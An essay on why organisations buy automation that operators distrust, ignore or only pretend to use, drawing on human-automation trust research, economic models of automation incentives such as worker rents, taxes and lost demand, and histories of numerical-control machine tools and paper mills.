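# Why organisations adopt automation that its operators do not trust or use

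## Adopters, operators and the ways automation goes wrong in use

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. Examples include an autopilot, the process controller in a paper mill, the drug alert on a hospital screen and the chatbot that drafts replies to customers. The adopter is the person or body that decides to buy, build or require such a system. The operator is the person who works with it and can follow, check, ignore or override its output. One person may be both in a small workshop, but in a large organisation the adopter is often an executive or a ministry, and the operator may have had no say in the purchase.

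Organisations sometimes pay for automation that its operators then ignore, follow without checking, or only pretend to use. Neglect and blind following were documented well before the current AI tools. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, includes an example of each. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefit to the mills. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Pretended use is harder to document because it can leave the same records as real use.

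Organisations buy and keep automation that its operators do not trust or use in large part because adopters and operators face different burdens, rewards and blame. To understand this, one has to distinguish several things that people usually lump together as "uptake".

### Adoption, trust and reliance

Adoption is the organisation's decision to install or require a system. Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the system will do its job well. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. Any of the three can occur without the others.

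Suppose the insurer buys a program that scores each motor claim for signs of fraud and recommends paying or investigating it. The insurer installs it in its northern office but not its southern one. Marta, who works in the northern office, thinks the scores are worthless. She decides every claim from the file and clicks "score reviewed" only because the screen will not close otherwise. The company has adopted the program, and the log records Marta as using it for every claim, but she neither trusts it nor relies on it. Her colleague Joel thinks the scores are rather good, but he seldom waits for them because each takes a minute to load and he has sixty claims to clear by five. Priya shares Marta's low opinion of the program, but she accepts nearly all of its scores because disagreeing with one means writing a justification that her manager will read.

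In the southern office, Tom used the same program at his last job and would trust it with most claims, but he has no access to it. Ines, who is behind on her queue, relies on a free chatbot that she considers unreliable and that her employer did not choose. She pastes claim descriptions into it and acts on the answers.

Lee and See explain cases like Joel's with a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this model. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but their workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it.

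Priya's case resembles a finding in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), in which students who thought aloud and gave interviews relied heavily on AI answers that they trusted little, and made little use of human experts whom they trusted more. The experts scored higher on knowledge, but students faced social barriers to asking them that they did not face with a machine. Such interviews can show that people do not always rely on what they trust most, but not how often this happens at work, where a manager may be watching. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who made decisions with AI advice. They concluded that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice when they should, and noted that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. A usage mandate, an employer's rule that staff must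 use a tool, can put operators in that position. It can also produce more people like Marta, and employers cannot distinguish her from Priya by counting clicks.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for what happens after adoption come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which classified the relations between people and automation as use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Researchers still apply these terms to AI tools, as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) does for engineering work where mistakes can endanger people.

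They define use as operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which means relying on automation when checking it, or doing without it, would give a better result. It can lead operators to monitor or decide badly, but the term does not imply malice. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation when relying on it would give a better result. Abuse occurs when designers automate functions, and managers implement the automation, without due regard for the consequences for human performance.

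Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse of automation by designers and adopters promotes both misuse and disuse by operators. Their account explains how abuse can lead to each, even though the two are opposite failures.

Parasuraman and Riley called false alarms a common cause of disuse. A designer who wants an alarm to miss nothing sets it to go off on slight evidence. If the event has a low base rate, meaning it occurs in few of the cases the alarm examines, most of the alarms may well be false, and operators learn to ignore them, including the true ones. Parasuraman and Riley traced many false alarms to designers who had not taken the base rate into account.

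Misuse can begin with the way managers divide the work. If a designer automates whatever technology can handle, the operator's job is a "by-product", in Parasuraman and Riley's phrase, consisting of the tasks that remain. Often the operator is left to monitor the machine and must notice a rare failure when it is nearly always right, perhaps while handling other duties and relying on a display that barely shows what it is doing. Workload, the machine's reliability and consistency, and the visibility of its state all affect how well people monitor, so an adopter who neglects them unintentionally encourages overreliance. Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about process plants, had already described the irony that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. The plant runs automatically in normal conditions, but a person is expected to take over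 in abnormal ones.

Parasuraman and Riley base their causal claim on a review of theory, experiments and incidents. The review identifies mechanisms but does not measure what share of misuse or disuse begins with designers and managers rather than with operators' own habits. The claim still changes where investigators look for a fault. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a commentary on accident investigation, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection from 2000 that calling an operator's behaviour complacent already blames the operator for missing a signal. An investigator who starts with abuse by designers and managers will first ask whether the job gave the operator a fair chance of catching the signal.

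This scheme has no term for pretended use. Marta's clicking counts as disuse if the scores would have improved her decisions. If the scores are worthless, she is handling the claims correctly and wasting a second on each. Either way, the logged click does not show that she used the score. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* similarly points out that a record of a person signing off on a piece of work does not establish that the work is correct.

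### Judging reliance against the best policy

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, compares operators with a rational decision maker, who relies on an aid only when that maximises gains or minimises losses. Failing to rely on the aid in those cases is disuse, and relying on it in other cases is misuse. Experimenters can make this comparison because they know how good the aid is. In one of the report's experiments, 67% of college students chose to ignore an aid's decisions even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, which is a clear case of disuse. In an office, where nobody has measured the aid and the staff on the same cases, the same percentage would not show disuse.

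The arithmetic in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows why a manager cannot judge the accuracy of operators' decisions from the usage rate alone. Suppose an aid is right in two thirds of yes-or-no cases, and operators follow it two thirds of the time. If they override it only when it is wrong, all their decisions are correct. If they override it only when it is right, just a third are correct.

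Raees and Papangelis found that two common research measures are weak because they don't account for whether the AI's advice was right. One is the share of decisions in which people agree with the AI, and the other is the share in which they switch to its answer. Each appeared in eight of their 22 studies.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a stricter measure. They define the reliance level as the probability that the decision maker goes with the AI, given that the AI and the person's own judgment disagree:

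γ = Pr[final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own]

The condition matters because, when the two recommendations agree, nobody can tell which one the person followed. The appropriate level of reliance is the γ of an ideally rational decision maker who sees the case and both recommendations. An operator with a higher γ over-relies, and one with a lower γ under-relies. But an operator can have the right γ and still do badly by following the aid in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall into the part caused by relying too much or too little and the part caused by following the aid in the wrong cases.

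Some invented figures for the insurer illustrate the split. Suppose the program alone decides 80% of claims correctly and a handler alone 70%. The baseline is the better of these, 80%. A rational person who saw everything the handler sees could reach 90%, so the partnership could add at most ten points. The handler, working with the program, gets 78%. Suppose also that a rational person who had to follow the program as often as this handler does, but could choose the best cases in which to do so, would reach 88%. The handler loses two points (90 minus 88) by relying on the program too much or too little, and ten points (88 minus 78) by failing to tell good recommendations from bad. A mandate to use the program more, or a warning to use it less, could recover at most the two points.

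People who cannot tell which recommendations deserve acceptance can rely on an AI too little in some cases and too much in others. This explains why experiments seem to show both problems. Teams of a person and an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which looks like under-reliance, but many of their errors are cases where the person accepted a wrong recommendation, which looks like over-reliance.

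Many studies judge reliance in hindsight, calling it appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object to it with an example of two identical loan applications. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded definition, it is right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate when one should expect it to do better than the person, given what one could know at the time. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, an unsure person who follows the AI acts appropriately even when the AI is wrong. The strategy-graded standard seems to me fairer for judging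 operators, but it is harder to apply because someone must first establish what the operator could have known.

Whether a choice is better depends on whose gains and losses are counted, and the adopter's may not be the operator's. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) describes three ways in which operators choose wrongly. They may not notice that they have a choice, they may misjudge what each option is worth, or they may knowingly take the option with the lower expected outcome. Priya could have a good reason to make the last error. If she gets the blame for an override that goes wrong but not for accepting a bad score, then accepting a score she believes is wrong is bad for the insurer but sensible for her, and better training would not change that.

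### Trust that matches what the automation can do

Lee and See argue that appropriate reliance on automation depends partly on trust that matches its true capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities, or overtrust, may lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them, or distrust, may lead to disuse. The aim is therefore to match operators' trust to what the system can do, which means low trust is correct if the system is poor. Adopters often describe the problem instead as getting operators to trust the system more.

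Lee and See describe several dimensions of the match between trust and capability. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the level of capability. Resolution is how finely trust reflects differences in capability. It would be poor if the insurer replaced its program with a far better one and the handlers' trust barely changed. Trust has functional specificity when it varies by function, as when a handler trusts the program on staged collisions but doubts it on thefts. It has temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability over time, for instance when the scores get worse for a month after repair prices rise. An operator whose trust is right on average but lacks functional specificity will trust the program too much on thefts and too little on staged collisions.

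To build this kind of trust, operators need information that Lee and See group into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was developed). Operators can learn something about performance from experience, if they find out how their cases turned out, but they depend on others to tell them the purpose. If an adopter bought the fraud program mainly to satisfy an auditor and does not say so, the handlers have to guess whether it was meant to help them.

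Even well-matched trust does not guarantee that people will rely on a system appropriately, as Joel's slow screen shows. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests of competence with generative AI, similarly treats trust and reliance as separate measurements, because a high or low trust score cannot establish good judgment. Assessing judgment requires checking whether trust changes with evidence about the system and whether the person's actions suit the risk of the task.

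### Why adopters buy, and how anyone can tell

The motives for adopting automation are economic, organisational and cognitive. An adopter with an economic motive expects to save wages or raise output by more than the system costs, a calculation that economists' cost models make precise. Organisational motives concern the adopter's position and include satisfying a regulator, keeping up with competitors and gaining control over how staff work. Cognitive motives are beliefs about what the system will do, which may rest on little more than an impressive demonstration. These motives overlap in practice. Parasuraman and Riley observed that the economic benefits that automation provides, "or is perceived to offer", draw public attention to its technical capabilities. An adopter who acts on a perceived saving has an economic motive that depends on a belief about what the system will do.

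No single kind of evidence covers both the purchase of an automated system and what happens afterwards. A model can show that buying a distrusted system could benefit a firm, but not that any firm bought one for that reason. Experiments can isolate causes, but their participants often have little at stake. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Records of deployed systems show how often operators override an aid across thousands of cases, but seldom why. Official investigations can reconstruct the sequence of events and decisions, but only in cases that went badly enough to prompt an investigation.

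## Economic models of the decision to automate

An insurer that is thinking of buying a claims program can compare the program's cost with what it pays people for the same work. Firms have motives other than cost, but cost is the one that economists can most easily write down. They do so with task models, which treat production as a list of tasks, each of which a worker or a machine can do. A firm automates a task when the machine's cost per unit of output is below the wage cost per unit:

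machine's price ÷ machine's output < wage ÷ worker's output

Suppose a claims handler costs an insurer $30 an hour and reviews ten claims in that time, or $3 a claim. On cost alone, the insurer would replace her with a program that reviews claims equally well for $2.50 each. If she cost only $24 an hour, or $2.40 a claim, the insurer would keep her. A rise in pay can therefore lead a firm to automate even if the program has not improved. Outside funding can have the same effect, for example when insurers or governments pay hospitals to install a system.

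The rule shows what is profitable for the firm. Society may gain less than the firm does, or even lose, because the firm's comparison can leave out displaced workers' losses, lost tax revenue and other firms' lost sales.

### So-so automation

Any saving satisfies the rule, however small. A program that cost $2.99 a claim would save the insurer only one cent per claim, but it would displace as many hours of work as one that cost 50 cents. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for automation that replaces workers but raises productivity little.

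A firm that automates whenever a machine costs less than a worker will adopt some so-so automation, which saves it very little. It automates first where the machine has the greatest advantage and stops where the machine and the worker cost the same, so the last tasks it automates save it almost nothing. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that these last tasks matter for policy because, if employment is already too low, leaving them to people keeps people in work with very little loss of output.

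The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank on technology policy, denies that so-so automation is common. ITIF's *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) grants that companies sometimes buy technology that does not pay off, but argues that companies doing so systematically would lose market share or go out of business. This argument does not apply to so-so automation, which does pay off for the firm. An insurer that saves one cent a claim has made no mistake and will not lose customers over it.

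In a policy brief for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Acemoglu and colleagues used self-checkout machines as an example, arguing that shoppers are slower than skilled cashiers. ITIF replied, more convincingly, that a fair comparison must also count the time shoppers spend waiting for a cashier, though it gave no figures for that time. A shop's accounts include cashiers' wages but not customers' time, so the shop may install the machines whether or not they save time overall.

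The strongest evidence against the idea concerns industrial robots. Watson's article for the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, cites a study of 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. In that study, greater use of robots tended to raise productivity and wages without changing total hours worked, though there was some sign of harm to low-skilled workers. It is therefore hard to call the typical factory robot of those years so-so. But an average cannot show what the last and least useful robots added, and the study did not cover checkouts or office software.

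Automation that saves little at first may also bring larger gains later. In a comment printed with the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, the labour economist Lawrence Katz gave the example of self-driving lorries. They might do little more than replace drivers at first, but could later lead to new roads, cheaper transport and wider markets for goods that producers now sell only locally.

### Worker rents

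A worker rent is the part of a wage that exceeds what the worker could earn elsewhere. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) show how rents can lead a firm to automate a task that a person does at a lower true cost.

Suppose a job pays $30 an hour, a machine can produce an hour's output for $25, and the worker would produce and earn $20 an hour elsewhere. If the firm automates, it gains $5 for each hour of work replaced, and the worker, who moves to the other job, loses $10. Together they are $5 worse off, because the machine costs $25 and frees an hour of labour worth only $20.

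Acemoglu and Restrepo state the general condition for inefficient automation as

wμ₁/ψ > m > wμ₀/ψ

Here w is the base wage of a group of workers, which is what they earn in jobs that pay no rent. The job at risk pays μ₁w, and the group earns μ₀w on average in the tasks left to people. The worker's output is ψ, and m is the machine's cost per unit of output. The machine has to be cheaper than the worker at the wage the firm pays, but more expensive than the worker at the wage that similar people earn on average. In the example, the worker and the machine produce the same output, and the condition is 30 > 25 > 20.

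If the worker offered to stay for $24, the firm would save more than it does with the machine, and the worker would earn more than in the other job. Such a pay adjustment would remove the inefficiency, and Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that this happens in models where firms and workers bargain efficiently. Their argument depends on rents that do not fully adjust. A national union contract or a licensing rule may fix the wage, or the firm may pay extra because workers would put in less effort for less money.

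High pay is not always a rent. If the job pays $10 more because it is dangerous, the worker who leaves it loses $10 in wages but also escapes a danger worth $10 to avoid. The firm's $5 saving is then also a gain to society.

The model also predicts which jobs firms will automate. Suppose one job pays $30 and another pays $22, people are equally productive in both, and the $25 machine could do either. The firm buys it only for the $30 job. So even if inventors are equally likely to build machines for either kind of job, firms will adopt them most in jobs with high rents.

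Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in US data from 1980 to 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and place of birth. For each of 49 industries, they estimated how far robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had reduced labour's share of income. They then assigned the lost tasks to groups based on the industries each group worked in and how much of the routine work it did.

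If automation destroys rents, meaning pay above what workers could otherwise earn, it should most hurt the members of a group who had rents to lose. Among groups with similar exposure to growing and shrinking industries, a group that lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks had wages fall by about 16% in the lower part of its own wage range and by 25 to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. Acemoglu and Restrepo read the extra fall as lost rent. They checked this reading by measuring how far workers had moved out of jobs that paid unusually well, jobs whose loss led to large pay cuts, and jobs that people seldom quit. From these measures, they estimated that the automated jobs had paid 19% to 45% more than the workers could otherwise earn, with a central estimate of 35%.

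The rents are credible because several measures agree, but the comparison between groups is not an experiment. Katz pointed to research on the declining power of US workers, and weaker bargaining power could have reduced the rents of some of the same groups even without automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for education, sex, work in manufacturing and shifts between industries, which removes part of this concern.

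They then estimated automation's effect on total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Cost savings raised it by 3% over the 36 years, but the efficiency lost by moving people out of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90% of that gain.

A rough calculation shows where this range comes from. Suppose a job pays $135 where comparable jobs pay $100, a rent of 35%, and automating it cuts the cost of the work by 30%. The firm saves $40.50 and the worker loses $35, which is 86% of the saving. If the job pays $120, a rent of 20%, the firm saves $36 and the worker loses $20, or 56%. Acemoglu and Restrepo get 90% and 60% after they add the effects on other workers and industries. At a rent of 50%, the worker's loss exceeds the firm's saving, and they find that automation would have lowered productivity by about half a percent.

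The 30% cost saving comes from industrial robots in manufacturing, and Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to every industry because they lacked data for other technologies. If the true saving were 40%, the worker's loss in the first case would be 65% of the firm's gain. If it were 20%, automation would have made the economy less productive. Their evidence that firms automated high-rent jobs is therefore stronger than their estimate of how much this reduced productivity.

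A 30% saving is large for the firm. A firm may gain a good deal from a machine that adds almost nothing to output, because most of the gain is money it previously paid in wages.

### Taxes on labour and machines

Taxes can make automation profitable for an employer but a loss for society, even where workers earn no rent. Suppose a worker would accept $20 in take-home pay for an hour's work. With a 25.5% tax on labour, the employer has to pay $26.85. An untaxed machine that does the same work for $25 saves the employer $1.85, but the government loses $6.85 in revenue. The machine therefore uses $25 of resources to save an hour that the worker values at $20.

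Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the US taxed labour at an effective rate of about 25.5% in the 2010s, and equipment and software at about 10%. The rate on equipment and software fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. An effective rate combines many separate taxes and deductions into one number.

For labour, the effective rate is the share of an employer's spending on a worker that has no value to the worker. It includes a payroll tax of 15.3% and an average income tax of about 10%. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that workers value a dollar of benefits, such as health insurance, at 65 cents. If an employer spends $90 on salary and $10 on benefits, taxes take almost $23 of the salary and the benefits are worth $3.50 less to the worker than they cost, so the effective rate is about 26%.

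The effective tax rate on a machine is the share of the investor's return that goes to taxes. It depends heavily on when the firm may deduct the purchase from its taxable income. For example, a machine might cost $100, bring in $105 a year later and then be worthless. The corporate tax rate is 21%.

- If the firm deducts the cost at once, it saves $21 in tax and so has put up only $79. A year later it pays 21% of $105 and keeps $82.95, which is 5% more than $79. The corporate tax has taken nothing from the 5% return.
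- If the firm has to wait a year to deduct the cost, it puts up the full $100. It then pays tax on its $5 profit and keeps $103.95. The return has fallen to 3.95%, so the tax has taken 21% of it.

The effective rate stays above zero for firms that finance a machine by selling shares, because shareholders still owe tax on their dividends and capital gains. Firms that borrow can also deduct the interest, which can make their rate negative, effectively a subsidy. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated a rate for each kind of firm and financing, then averaged the rates, weighting each by its share of investment. They found that the average rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, and that faster deductions explained about half of the decline since then.

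The 2017 reform allowed firms to deduct the full cost at once only until 2022. In July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act made the immediate deduction permanent for most equipment and off-the-shelf software that firms acquire after 19 January 2025. It also let firms immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States. The permanent deduction should keep the tax rate on new equipment, calculated by the method of Acemoglu and colleagues, closer to 5% than to the 10% of the 2010s.

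Watson objects that firms have always been able to deduct wages immediately, so an immediate deduction for machines merely treats the two alike. That is correct for the corporate income tax, but the 25.5% tax on labour consists mostly of payroll tax and personal income tax. Firms pay no payroll tax on machines, and the tax that a machine's owner pays on dividends is much smaller by this estimate.

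ITIF disputes the labour figure itself, arguing that employers pass payroll taxes on to workers as lower wages and that workers pay their own income tax, so neither tax makes labour more expensive for the firm. If wages fell by the full amount of the tax, firms would have no tax reason to prefer a machine. But people would then have to work just as much for less take-home pay, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that they would not. In their baseline, a 1% rise in the share of pay that workers keep increases hours worked by 0.7%, so employers bear part of the tax.

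Economists disagree about how heavily a country should tax capital. Acemoglu and colleagues put the best US rates at about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, whereas the US now taxes labour more heavily than capital. Their result depends on the assumption that a higher capital tax would not reduce saving much. Discussing the paper, Robert Hall suggested that if the supply of capital were perfectly elastic, the best capital tax would be around 10%, which is what the US charged. Watson notes that many economists favour no tax on capital, because investment eventually raises wages.

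The more important gap for explaining adoption is that the paper measures the incentive to automate but not how firms respond to it. Olivier Blanchard, another economist in the discussion, was disappointed that it had so little direct evidence that relative taxes affect automation. Eric Zwick, who has studied the deductions, noted that they change only the timing of tax payments and are worth little when interest rates are low. He also cited studies in which employment held steady or rose where firms benefited more from faster deductions, though one found that firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. The tax code makes machines cheaper relative to people, but these studies do not show that it caused many firms to replace workers.

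### Lost demand

Rents and taxes can distort a firm's decision to automate even when it has no competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a problem that arises only when firms compete. Because workers are also customers, replacing them reduces sales. The firm that automates keeps the whole saving in wages, but the lost sales are spread across every firm in the industry.

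In their model, N identical firms each choose α, the fraction of tasks to automate. Replacing a worker who earns w with a machine that costs c saves s = w − c. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)w from the industry's sales. Later tasks are harder to automate than earlier ones, so the firm also bears a cost of friction, (k/2)α². Its profit per task, compared with no automation anywhere, is

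sα − ℓᾱ − (k/2)α²

where ᾱ is the average rate across all the firms. One firm's choice makes up only 1/N of that average, so the firm bears only ℓ/N of the sales that it destroys with each task. It automates until the next task would add nothing to its profit, which gives the equilibrium rate:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms could choose a single rate together, they would count the whole loss of sales and pick the cooperative rate:

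α = (s − ℓ)/k

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. It is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of competitors.

If the wage is 1 and the machine costs 0.3 per task, each automated task saves a firm 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of lost pay, so each automated task reduces demand by 0.35. With friction of 1 and very many firms, each firm automates 70% of its tasks, whereas firms deciding together would automate 35%.

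In this example, when every firm automates 70% of its tasks, each saves 0.49 per task in wages, loses 0.245 in sales and spends 0.245 on friction, so it makes the same profit as if nobody had automated. At 35%, each would have gained about 0.06. Yet a firm that refuses to automate while the others go to 70% loses the 0.245 in sales and saves nothing. Automating 70% is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, so the problem would remain even if every manager understood it, and a voluntary agreement to automate less would not last. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on each automated task, here about 0.35, would bring the firms down to the cooperative rate.

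Better machines widen the gap in this model. If a machine produces more than a worker, each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals, but they all expand together and none gains market share.

The size of the gap depends on what people spend and how quickly they find new work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's values are illustrative, and other values lead to very different results. The table keeps the wage, machine cost and friction from the example, so firms in a market with many competitors always automate 70% of tasks.

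| Share of income workers spend in the industry | Share of lost pay they recover | Demand loss per task | Cooperative rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0.35 | 35% | 35 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.125 | 57.5% | 12.5 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.025 | 67.5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.07 | 63% | 7 |
| 50% | 100% | 0 | 70% | 0 |

Recovering only 30% of lost pay is a pessimistic assumption. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, most estimates of the lasting loss of earnings after a job loss are between 5 and 25%. Workers would then recover 75 to 95% of lost pay, and the gap would shrink to between 2.5 and 12.5 points. But those estimates come from times when most people kept their jobs, and recovery could be slower if AI displaced many workers at once. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, the gap would reverse and firms would automate too little.

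The spending assumption favours the argument just as much, since claims handlers do not spend half their income on insurance. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. That is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but it also means that firms in a single industry would gain little by limiting automation together, since most of the lost sales are in other industries.

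The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Relaxing this assumption lowers the equilibrium rate only slightly. With seven firms, the rate is 65% if owners spend nothing in the industry and about 61% if they spend half their profits there. The cooperative rate is 35% in both cases. Money that owners spend on their own industry's products returns to them as revenue, so it cannot replace spending by customers who have lost their pay.

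The loss in the basic model is in money incomes, while output never falls. When demand drops, the price drops, and the industry sells the same quantity for less money. Owners and displaced workers have lower money incomes, but anyone whose income has held up can buy more with it. The model measures welfare by adding up incomes, which leaves out this benefit to buyers.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest testing their model against industry profits. If the model is right, profits should fall as an industry's firms lay off large numbers of workers, whereas ordinary cost-cutting should raise them. They say that too few workers have been displaced so far for this effect to show. For now, the model shows that firms could rationally automate until their industry as a whole gains nothing, but not that this has happened in any industry.

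### The missing operator

These models help explain why organisations buy automation with small benefits. A small saving is enough for a firm to automate, and that saving may come at the expense of wages, tax revenue or other firms' sales. However, none of the models includes an operator who trusts or distrusts the machine. Each task goes to either a worker or a machine, and nobody checks the machine's output, ignores it or marks it as reviewed without reading it. The firm also knows in advance exactly how much the machine will produce.

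Adding an operator can reverse the decision. In the example of worker rents, the firm gained $5 an hour by replacing a $30 worker with a $25 machine. Suppose the firm has to keep an operator, also at $30 an hour, who does not trust the machine and spends 12 minutes of every hour redoing its work. That time costs $6, so the firm now loses $1 an hour. If the machine had cost $29, two minutes of redoing work each hour would have cancelled the gain. Before anyone has used the machine, the firm has to guess how much time the operator will spend on this.

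## Organisational and cognitive motives: theories and factory histories

Firms rarely check whether the machines they bought have cut costs, according to *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979), a history of automatic machine tools. A firm that bought them only to cut costs would want to know. The people who want a machine make the case for it, so their forecasts are usually optimistic, and few of them care to document a mistake once the machine is installed. Adopters may also want benefits that never appear in the accounts, such as control over how people work or the good opinion of outsiders. Only some of these aims require operators to use the machine, since the organisation can achieve the others just by owning it.

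### Control over the shop floor

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. In the 1940s, skilled machinists set the speed and path of the cut by hand, so they largely decided how fast the work went. They often worked more slowly than they could, partly because managers might lower the piece rate for a job that machinists finished quickly. Managers had been trying to stop this slow working for decades.

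After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to make a machine tool run by itself. General Electric (GE), Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the system recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. The other method, numerical control, started from the engineering drawing. A programmer turned the shape of the part into a mathematical description, then into a path for the cutting tool, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on a tape. Record-playback still depended on a machinist's skill, which the designers of numerical control hoped to do without.

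Record-playback needed no programmers or computers, and Noble reports it was as accurate as numerical control. Yet GE never really marketed it, because it drew little interest from the machine-tool and aircraft companies that saw it demonstrated. "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do," one visitor said. A GE engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds and output, whereas numerical control gave that control to management, "and why shouldn't we have it?" GE's machinists had led the biggest strike in the company's history in 1946, shortly before its engineers began the automation project. Noble concludes that firms chose numerical control partly to take control of production away from machinists.

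If managers buy a machine for this reason, one would expect them to limit what operators may do with it, and operators to look for ways around the limits. Both happened. The new machines could not make accurate parts unless someone corrected for worn tools, rough castings and programming errors, so operators needed a dial that changed the cutting speed. In many shops they set the dial to 70 or 80% of the programmed speed and left it there. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130%. Others locked the dials and then had trouble producing usable parts. Managers who had put unskilled people on the machines soon reversed that decision.

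Noble also compared GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had similar machines, products and staff numbers. GE did not allow operators at Lynn to edit the programs, so if a faulty program stopped a machine on the night shift, when the programmers were at home, it would probably stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, operators routinely edited programs, and a programmer there told Noble that the operator knew best. The Norwegian factory also had an unusually powerful union, so GE may not have been able to copy its rules.

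Noble himself lists practical reasons for choosing numerical control. The US Air Force wanted complex aircraft parts that record-playback could not make, and numerical control promised larger savings on the templates and fixtures that guide a cut. The Air Force also spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959, and from 1955 it bought, installed and maintained more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. Until 1953, only one machine-tool builder had invested its own money. Noble says he emphasises managerial control because other accounts leave it out, which justifies discussing it but does not show that it mattered most.

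Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects in the mid-1950s to build automatic controllers for machine tools. The firms abandoned all four when the expected market failed to appear. British managers presumably wanted control over their machinists too, so the US Air Force's money probably did more to create the American market than managers' desire for control did.

Historians raised similar doubts about Noble's book on the subject, *Forces of Production* (1984). According to his obituary in Technology and Culture, *David F. Noble* (2011), the labour historian David Brody found the book dogmatic and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what industry wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired its research but thought it neglected economic explanations.

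In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of a machining company, argued that small workshops had adopted numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Kuttner had never seen the switch succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. The journalist James Fallows doubted that small workshops owned most of the machines, since plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of them in 1983. But he agreed that Noble had overstated the loss of skill.

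Noble's evidence for the control motive is stronger for what managers did after the purchase than for the purchase itself. The need to cut complicated aircraft parts can explain why a firm bought numerically controlled machines, but not why it stopped operators from correcting a program. Programmers did fear that operators lacked the training to do so. But when Noble pressed two managers in Connecticut on why operators could not write even simple programs, the managers ran out of technical reasons and admitted that they did not want operators to write them.

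Shoshana Zuboff describes the paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers in her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), a ten-year study of eight companies, three of which made pulp or paper, according to Kirkus Reviews. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, sets out the book's argument with extensive quotations. Operators who had judged pulp by its feel and smell now had to judge it from numbers on a screen. They felt they could no longer see or touch their work, and they distrusted the data. One said that learning to trust the technology meant knowing what a number actually meant.

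Managers had reasons not to teach operators to understand the data. Operators who understood it might end up knowing more about the process than their managers did, and one worker told Zuboff that management was afraid to let workers learn too much. At one mill, operators used a cost-tracking system to run the process more cheaply, and managers then took over the work. Managers who guard knowledge in this way can cause the distrust they later complain about.

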